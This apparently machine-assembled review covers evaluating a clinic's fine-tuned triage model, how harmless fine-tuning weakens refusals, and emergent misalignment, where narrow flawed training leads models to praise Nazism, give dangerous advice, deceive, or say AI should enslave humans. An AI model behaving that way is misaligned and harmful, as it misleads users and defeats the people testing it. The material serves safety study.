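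Messages can also change after training. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then tested it on other subjects. With plain LoRA, accuracy was 77.7% on OpenBookQA, 48.3% on health questions and 37.4% on law. Some of that drop reflects harder questions, but more seriously, the model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.098 on OpenBookQA to 0.352 on law. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on law was about 73%. Bayesian-LoRA reduced ECE to 0.165 on law and from 0.342 to 0.129 on health, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.227 on law and 0.174 on health. DALorRA still had an ECE of about 0.15 on college chemistry and physics. These methods reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but a good deal of it remains.

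An adapter can also apply what it learns to new data. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) reports that training on English-language medical exam questions improved accuracy by 5.2% on Chinese exams and 3.8% on Indian exams. Medical facts are similar across countries, but triage rules may differ between two clinics in the same city.

The clinic can look for shortcuts by editing messages in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing "Saturday" to "Tuesday" or deleting a footer, and checking whether the model's label changes. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for suspicious features. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a short test that a computer can run on any text, and another language model edits text to check whether the pattern affects the answers. With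 50 messages, staff can do much of this by hand. If they find a shortcut, they should add messages that break it, such as routine requests sent on a Saturday.

The clinic also needs to keep each patient's messages together when it divides the data. Otherwise the model may recognise a patient's writing or condition and score well without learning the rules. *MedSlice* (2025), for example, trained models on 487 clinical notes, with no patient in both the training and test sets.

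### What 20 held-out messages can show

Suppose the adapted model sorts 16 of 20 held-out messages correctly. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 98% for its accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because it relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples. If the model sorted all 20 correctly, the formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model can't make errors.

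The Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples. For an observed accuracy p on n messages, with z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 correct out of 20, the interval is 58% to 92%, so the clinic can't tell whether its model gets one message in 12 wrong or two in five. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. With 80 correct out of 100, it narrows to 71% to 87%, and getting within five points either way takes about 250 messages. These figures assume that the messages are independent, so ten messages from one patient provide less information than ten from different patients. Neither formula works for macro-F1, because it is not a simple average over messages.

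A comparison of two methods on the same messages depends only on the messages where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the adapter gets 16 right and the best prompt gets 14, with the adapter right on four messages that the prompt gets wrong and the prompt right on two that the adapter gets wrong. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 69% of the time. With six such messages, the result would be convincing only if the same method got all six right, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

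The clinic should test the model separately on emergencies. Even if the model catches all 26 emergencies in a test set, its true miss rate could be as high as 11%. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The clinic can find more emergencies by searching its archive for alarming words, but it should report those results separately, because the search is more likely to find emergencies that are easy to recognise.

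### A procedure for the clinic

1. Two nurses label all 50 messages independently, discuss their disagreements, and add any rule they settle on to the written triage instructions.
2. Staff label at least 100 newer messages from other patients in the same way, along with as many extra emergencies as they can find. Nobody uses these messages to choose prompts or settings.
3. The clinic runs the starting recipe's cross-validation on the original 50 messages, keeping each patient's messages in one group.
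4. A nurse rechecks the messages with the highest held-out loss, without seeing the model's answer. If any labels change, the clinic repeats the cross-validation.
5. The clinic trains the chosen settings with five seeds on all 50 messages. If the five models often disagree on unlabelled messages from the archive, it needs more training examples or a lower learning rate.
6. It fits the temperature on the held-out predictions from cross-validation and decides which probabilities are low enough to send a message to a nurse.
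7. It runs the final test once, comparing all five adapters with the best prompt on the same messages. It counts missed emergencies separately.

The prompt also affects how well the adapter works. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that LoRA raised F1 scores on clinical reasoning by 8% to 12% with most prompts but lowered them by 2% with the simplest one. The clinic should therefore try a few prompts with the adapter during cross-validation. It should stay with the best prompt and keep collecting labelled messages unless all five adapters clearly beat that prompt in the final test.

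## What harmless training data does to a model's refusals

An adapter can pass the clinic's final test and still make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even if nothing in the training data is harmful. Training on general instructions and answers usually weakens refusals, while training on a single task, such as exam questions, often leaves them almost unchanged. Researchers can describe part of what changes inside the model, but they disagree about the cause and have done little testing with datasets as small as the clinic's.

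In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that aligned models refused less after fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets. They suggested that the model might forget its alignment training, or that practice at being helpful might outweigh what it had learned about avoiding harm.

### Which data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They produced 138 fine-tuned models by training eight aligned chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five public datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with answers, while GSM8K contains only school mathematics problems and MedQA only medical exam questions.

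Each LoRA run took 200 steps of eight examples, or 1,600 examples in all. The settings were close to the clinic's starting recipe, with a learning rate of 0.0002, but the adapters covered only the attention matrices. Three seeds for each model and dataset gave 120 adapters. The researchers also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, which produced 18 more models. They tested every model on 288 harmful requests and counted an answer as compliant if it gave real help, even partial help with a warning.

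The table shows how many models became at least ten percentage points more likely to comply:

| Training | Models | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on instruction datasets | 72 | 63 |
| LoRA on single-task datasets | 48 | 3 |
| Full fine-tuning on instruction datasets | 18 | 18 |

The overall figure of 84 out of 138 therefore depends on the mix of datasets. A study with more single-task data would have found a lower share.

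The size of the change varied a lot between models. These are the ranges of harmful compliance for three of them:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, instruction datasets | LoRA, single-task datasets | Full fine-tuning, instruction datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% | Not tested |

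OLMo 2 is the exception among the single-task runs. Fine-tuning on MedQA left its refusals intact, but fine-tuning on GSM8K raised its compliance with harmful requests to between 24% and 36%. The same mathematics problems had little effect on the other seven models. Ministral 8B had the worst result, complying with 24.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 91.7% after one run on Code-Alpaca.

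Refusals also vary with the random seed used in training. Three Qwen3-14B adapters trained on Code-Alpaca differed only in their seeds but complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. A safety result from one of the clinic's five adapters may therefore not apply to the other four.

The clinic's triage adapter learns a single task with one-word answers, so it resembles the safer group. An adapter that drafts replies to patients would be closer to Alpaca or Dolly and would probably affect refusals more.

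However, single-task data aren't reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model trained on the same dataset complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. An answer can avoid a request without refusing it, but such answers are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in training settings or answer format seem more likely causes.

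### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in both models that Cao and colleagues trained with both methods. Across the nine runs on instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 44% of harmful requests after LoRA and 76% after full fine-tuning. The averages for Qwen3-8B were 27% and 52%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It used only one learning rate for each method and did not test adapters that also cover the feed-forward matrices, as the clinic's recipe does. Those adapters might do more damage. The fully fine-tuned models wrote less fluent answers, and the two judge models agreed on 93.3% of them, compared with 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers. That disagreement is far too small to account for the difference between the methods.

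Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, compared the methods on two smaller models, with much less data in most runs. A judge model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average ratings:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
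| SamSum (summaries of conversations) | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for their similarity to harmful data | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

LoRA protected the Llama model well but made little difference to the Qwen model. Training Qwen on 100 mathematics problems did more damage than training it on 100 general instructions, the opposite of the usual pattern in the larger study. The Llama model's harmfulness scores were no higher after LoRA training on SamSum and GSM8K than before, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

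LoRA is therefore the safer choice on average, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals survive.

### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or it may still distinguish them internally but act on the distinction less often. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

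They used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total here means "harmful" and a low one "harmless". The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose two places to read the hidden states. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers read the last token of the request, and then the last formatting token, where the model computes the first token of its answer.
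2. For each layer and place in the aligned model, train a probe to tell 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones.
3. Freeze these probes and apply them to the fine-tuned models, using 288 new requests of each kind.
4. Take the difference between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests and divide it by the spread of the scores. Then divide the result by the aligned model's result, so that 1 means the probe separates the requests as well as before.

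Freezing the probes is important. A new probe trained on each fine-tuned model could find the information even if it had moved, while a frozen probe works only if the information is still there in the same form. The table shows the median results:

| Place | Refusals weakened (84 models) | Refusals kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

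At the end of the request, harmful and harmless requests were as far apart as they had been originally in all 138 models, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, they were much closer together than originally in the models with weakened refusals. The gap between the average scores shrank to 53% of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes reduce the separation to 0.53/1.30 = 0.41 of its original value, close to the median of 0.38.

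Training on harmless data changed the scores of harmful requests but not those of harmless ones. The scale is set so that the aligned model averages 0 on harmless requests and 1 on harmful ones. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, a question about how to rob a bank scored 1.02 just before the answer. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model answered it. After training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

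The same pattern appeared within single models. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores did not reliably predict which requests would be answered, so the answered requests weren't simply the borderline cases.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take in speech and other sounds. Fine-tuning suppressed the models' refusals but did not impair their ability to detect harmful content.

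### What the probes can and cannot show

The results are strong evidence that fine-tuning did not erase the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because a frozen probe could still separate them well. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, and that information might not affect whether the model refuses.

The probes may also detect differences in style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. Matching the requests by length did not change the result. But with requests from other collections, the aligned model's probes were less accurate, and in models with weakened refusals the separation fell to 0.84 at the end of the request and to 0.46 just before the answer. The two positions therefore still differed, but the separation at the end of the request was now affected too.

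Some change just before the answer is normal, since fine-tuning trains the model on how to begin its answers. To check this, Cao and colleagues trained separate probes to detect whether a request was long or short. Just before the answer, the separation between long and short requests fell to 0.72 in models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in models that didn't. The separation between harmful and harmless requests differed much more between the two groups, at 0.87 in models that kept their refusals and 0.38 in models that didn't.

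The probes at the second place, just before the answer, may only measure how inclined the model is to refuse. In the aligned models, they scored 47% to 83% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts as "harmful", and models often refuse such prompts. The probes at the end of the request did so for only 1% to 6%. A lower score just before the answer may therefore be another sign of weaker refusals, not their cause. Researchers could test this by restoring the original hidden state at that point and checking whether the refusals return.

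The probes could still be useful without an answer to that question. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, those with lower separation just before the answer tended to comply with harmful requests more often, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. A developer could use separation to rank adapters without generating any answers. But the values aren't comparable between models, so they can't replace a direct test of refusals.

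The main results also exclude models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one such model separately. After training on instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so they couldn't fairly compare its refusals before and after.

### Three explanations

A refusal usually starts with words such as "I can't help", and the rest of the answer follows from them. In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that alignment training mostly changes these first words. Fine-tuning on helpful answers would then make helpful openings more likely, even for harmful requests. The probe results fit this explanation well, because the change appears just before the first word. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes the related argument that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing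 it.

This explanation is incomplete. Training on GSM8K also teaches the model how to begin its answers, but it left refusals intact in seven of the eight models. Perhaps mathematics problems are so unlike ordinary requests that the new openings don't carry over, but that wouldn't explain the OLMo 2 result.

**The shape of the loss steers training towards sensitive weights.** Springer and colleagues try to explain why training on harmless data such as mathematics can affect a model's refusals. Earlier research suggests that refusals depend on a small number of directions in which the weights can change. If there are 1,000 such directions in a model with eight billion weights, a random change puts only about one eight-millionth of its squared size into them. Training on mathematics would therefore almost never affect refusals if it changed the weights at random.

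They argue that the direction of training changes along the way. A model with two weights, x and s, shows how. Suppose the task depends on x, refusals depend on s, both weights start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xs. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −0.2x, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only x. That step increases x, which makes the slope nonzero, so later steps change s too. After a short training time t, x is about t and s is about 0.1t². If the damage to refusals is 50s², it is about 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

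Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result: early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴, where t is the training time. The proof assumes that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, that the first steps of training barely move the model along them, and that the curvature of the loss then bends training towards them.

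The experiments support only part of the theory. The researchers confirmed that a few directions matter far more than the rest, but they did not measure the curvature that is supposed to cause the drift, because that takes too much computation. Instead, they calculated how much of the finished weight change lay in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness, which the researchers think may be due to LoRA's intruder dimensions. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight change, so the clinic would have to train an adapter first.

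The timing of the damage doesn't show whether the theorem explains it. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 after 200. Growth in proportion to t⁴ would have turned 9 points into 144 by step 50, so any such phase must have ended before then. The theorem also concerns the probabilities of answers, which needn't rise and fall with compliance.

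Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a different pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. They identified a direction of weight change that makes the model less safe and measured how far training moved the weights in that direction. The weights moved quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. This suggests that the model can tolerate some change before its safety collapses. The two studies used different measures of safety and different amounts of data, so their timings aren't directly comparable.

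**Some harmless examples resemble harmful ones.** In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared training examples by the hidden states they produce in the model or the direction in which they push its weights. By these measures, an example that looks innocent can resemble harmful data. Springer and colleagues tested 100 Alpaca examples selected in this way. With full fine-tuning, the selected examples raised the Llama model's harmfulness rating to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples. With LoRA, they were slightly less harmful than the random ones for Llama, but more harmful for Qwen.

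Scores of this kind can mislead when a task has short answers. Wang and colleagues found that, without a correction for the size of the weight change, examples with shorter answers tended to get higher risk scores even when they did no more damage. The clinic's one-word labels could therefore look riskier than they are.

The three explanations are compatible. Certain examples may push the weights in sensitive directions, and this change may show up mainly in how answers begin. All three imply that removing harmful content from the training data isn't enough to preserve refusals. Other researchers blame poor training settings for most of the loss of refusals, which could also be true without ruling out the other explanations.

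Experiments could show which explanation matters most. If the first few words of a response matter most, training that leaves their probabilities unchanged should preserve most refusals, whatever the examples resemble. If resemblance matters most, training on mathematics problems rewritten as ordinary requests should do little damage as long as the model's internal representations of them bear little resemblance to those of harmful data. To support the geometric theory, a measurement of curvature made before training would have to correctly predict which new datasets will weaken refusals.

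### Medical models

Results for models trained on medical data are mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested general and medical models on 1,100 questions about dangerous subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. A judge model checked each answer for unsafe medical content.

| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | 1.6% |
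| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (general) | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | 22.6% |

All the medical models did worse than the general model of the same family, but by very different amounts. The comparison measures the effect of medical training only if the medical model started from the aligned general model. If UltraMedical's developers started from a base model, UltraMedical may never have had the refusals it appears to have lost.

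*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing two medical models alongside the Qwen3 models their developers started from. It uses Japanese conversations designed to get the model to break medical ethics, and scores safety from 1 to 10. Medical training lowered the score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight one.

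Some other medical models became safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to models that controlled a simulated hospital robot, and compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models carried out fewer harmful instructions than their counterparts. On average, the rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest MedGemma model was safer than its general counterpart, while the smallest was less safe.

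The UltraMedical models were also safer than their counterparts in the robot test, although Li and colleagues had found one of them far less safe than the general Llama. Much of this discrepancy is probably because every Llama model in the robot test carried out more than 60% of the harmful instructions, which left few refusals for medical training to weaken. A model can refuse dangerous questions in a conversation but obey dangerous orders as a robot controller, so a safety result from one setting may not apply to the other.

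Deliberate safety training can also make a medical model safer. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes medical models that received such training. The two largest, with 70 and 72 billion weights, resisted attempts to get around their refusals much better than their general counterparts. The 8-billion-weight Llama version did slightly worse, with a failure rate of 22% compared with 17% for its counterpart. Because of the added safety training, these results don't show what medical data do on their own.

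Medical training can also change safety behaviours other than refusal. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, such as a patient who denied drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. A medically trained Qwen3-8B reversed 14 of its 28 initially correct judgements (50%), compared with 27% for the original model. A triage model with this weakness could miss an emergency because the patient insists that nothing is wrong, and a test of refusals wouldn't detect the weakness.

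### From 1,600 examples to 50

Most of this evidence comes from datasets much larger than the clinic's. Springer and colleagues used training sets of 100 examples or more, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 examples caused a severe loss of refusals. None of the experiments described here used only tens of harmless examples.

The number of training steps is more comparable. The clinic's cross-validation runs take 15 to 50 steps, and Cao and colleagues found a median rise of 9 points after 25 steps in the runs that ended with weakened refusals. Their models had seen 200 different examples by then, while the clinic's model would have seen the same 40 messages five times. Repetition might limit the damage by keeping the change narrow, or increase it by pushing the weights repeatedly in the same direction.

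In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared how often manipulative prompts got past the model's refusals after each of six training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and training on preferences. The methods gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, and clear differences appeared only at 200,000 to 400,000. The clinic's 40 messages, at 200 tokens each and with five passes, come to 40,000 tokens, so changing the training method may make little difference to the clinic. However, similar results don't mean that any of the methods left the original refusals intact.

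None of these studies included a meta-learned model. The developer's training on other tasks could weaken such a model's refusals, just as other fine-tuning can, and each later adaptation step might affect them more than it would in an ordinary model.

ABMLL's penalty keeps the adapted weights close to the shared starting point, but this may not prevent a loss of refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that even a small change to the weights can do a lot of damage if it lies in a sensitive direction. The developer should therefore measure refusals in the original aligned model, after meta-training, and after adaptation to several clinics. Otherwise a clinic might blame its own 50 messages for a loss that happened before it received the model.

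## How flawed data in one narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning on flawed answers to one narrow task can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have produced it by training on insecure code and on bad medical advice, even with very small adapters. Most of their datasets had thousands of examples, a large share of them wrong, so a few mislabelled messages probably won't cause it at the clinic. Training on replies to patients written by another language model is a bigger risk.

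### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

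The researchers measured this with eight everyday questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored many answers to each question for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Three kinds of control model did not develop similar behaviour:

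- models trained on secure code
- models trained to comply with harmful requests
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for teaching

The last control shows that flawed code alone isn't enough to change behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers also matters. Slipping a flaw into code for a user who wants a working program looks malicious in a way that supplying one for a lesson doesn't.

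Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals can miss the problem. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked the models to answer in Python code, which resembled the training data. The clinic should therefore ask unrelated questions in its triage format as well as in plain conversation.

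### Small adapters can cause it

*Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports as training data. Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that a 14-billion-weight model reached 40% misaligned answers while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Turner and colleagues' smallest adapter was a rank-1 LoRA pair on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 weights, about a millionth of the number in an eight-billion-weight model.

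*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. A low rank doesn't prevent it, because rank limits how many independent directions a matrix can change in, but not how large the change is. The paper set α to 256 for the rank-1 adapter, which multiplies BA by 256, compared with 2 in the clinic's recipe.

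A higher adapter rank may still worsen the effect. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 questions about photographs of faces, paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked the model about unrelated photographs, sampled three answers to each question and kept the worst. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average severity of these answers rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256.

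However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Gulati and Raval set α equal to the rank, a convention that calls for lower learning rates at higher ranks, but they used the same learning rate for every rank. That could explain some or all of the increase.

The results were very different in their text-only test, where the severity score was only 1.2 at rank 8, close to the original model's, and 41.2 at rank 128. A clinic that adapts a model to photographs of rashes and tests it only with text could miss most of the damage.

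### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's hidden states into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search had four steps:

1. Measure each feature's activity on a set of test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on flawed data.
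2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each feature to the original model's hidden states, or subtract it from those of a misaligned model, and see how the answers change. Researchers call this steering.
4. Read the texts that activate the most influential features.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm and satire.

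One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and flawed data strengthen the bad ones. Suppose a model answers in the style of a reckless character 1% of the time and in its usual style otherwise. The reckless style gives bad advice 90% of the time and the usual style 1%. A bad answer about car repair then has a probability of 1.9% and a loss of 3.97. If training on bad car repair advice raises the reckless share to 50%, the probability rises to 45.5% and the loss falls to 0.79. Advice about money and marriage gets worse too, because the model also uses the reckless style for those subjects.

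The example doesn't explain why the model fails to learn the seemingly simpler lesson of being reckless only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. The paper's own question is whether the spread would surprise someone who knew how similar the base model's internal representations of the data were.

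Later experiments mostly support the persona account:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.
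- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions before any flawed fine-tuning, which makes them more plausible as a cause.
- OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features weaken during flawed training. Reactivating them realigned the models, but many of the best ones had little power to misalign the original model when the researchers turned them down.

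Steering shows that these features can produce or suppress the behaviour, but fine-tuning may also work through other mechanisms. The evidence for other proposed internal signs is weaker. Turner and colleagues reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned suddenly during training, but Rao and colleagues found that such turns didn't consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

### How common the bad answers are

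The published rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), the same set of answers gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after it was trained on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% after it was trained on toilet humour. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that flawed data have made a model malicious.

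The usual test also has only eight questions, so a model that always misbehaves on one and never on the others has a misbehaviour rate of 12.5%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that one of the eight asks how to make money quickly. If a model trained on risky financial advice answers that question badly, this shows only that it learned its task. These problems cast doubt on small effects, but they can't explain a rise from 0% to 40% or 50%.

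Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a much larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items from the training domain and left incoherent answers out of the scores. They trained LoRA adapters for eight open models on 13 flawed datasets. Their score is the increase in bad answers as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. These are the averages for six of the models:

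| Model | Misalignment score | Change in coherent answers | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 points | +0.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |

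Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. Qwen3-8B kept its general ability but gave far fewer coherent answers, so its score is based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers.

The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but neither result shows that new models are immune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and its adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma 4's average was low, but it scored 0.425 for deception. Each result also comes from a single training run.

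The original insecure-code dataset had little effect in this study. On average across the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, though it increased discrimination. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

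### Reversing it with correct data

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But some behaviours in a broader test had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so data from another field may suppress the broader misalignment without fixing the insecure coding that the model first learned.

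Rao and colleagues give a reason to doubt very fast reversals. They trained their model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and further bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. It isn't clear whether answer length also affected the GPT-4o result.

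Gulati and Raval found that further training on harmless answers reduced misalignment but did not remove it. According to Domingues and colleagues, some interventions only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. A simpler option for the clinic is to delete the adapter, correct the data and train a new adapter on the original model.

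### How much flawed data it takes

Two studies trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, misalignment appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure, and even then it was mild.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, report a higher threshold. Wrong advice on health, finance or law had a noticeable effect only when it made up more than about 75% of the data, and bad code had no noticeable effect at any level they tested. In their conclusion, they warn of a dramatic loss of safety with just 10% wrong data, but their graphs of moral alignment don't support this.

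Different sampling methods may explain part of the disagreement about health advice. Ouyang and colleagues had the model give its most probable answer each time, so a harmful answer with a probability of 10% would rarely or never appear, although such answers do appear when researchers sample repeatedly.

The threshold may also be lower than 25%. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active with only 5% wrong data, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Gulati and Raval report a severity score of 39.12 ± 1.51 with 10% harmful data. They report the same figures for rank 8 with all-harmful data, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

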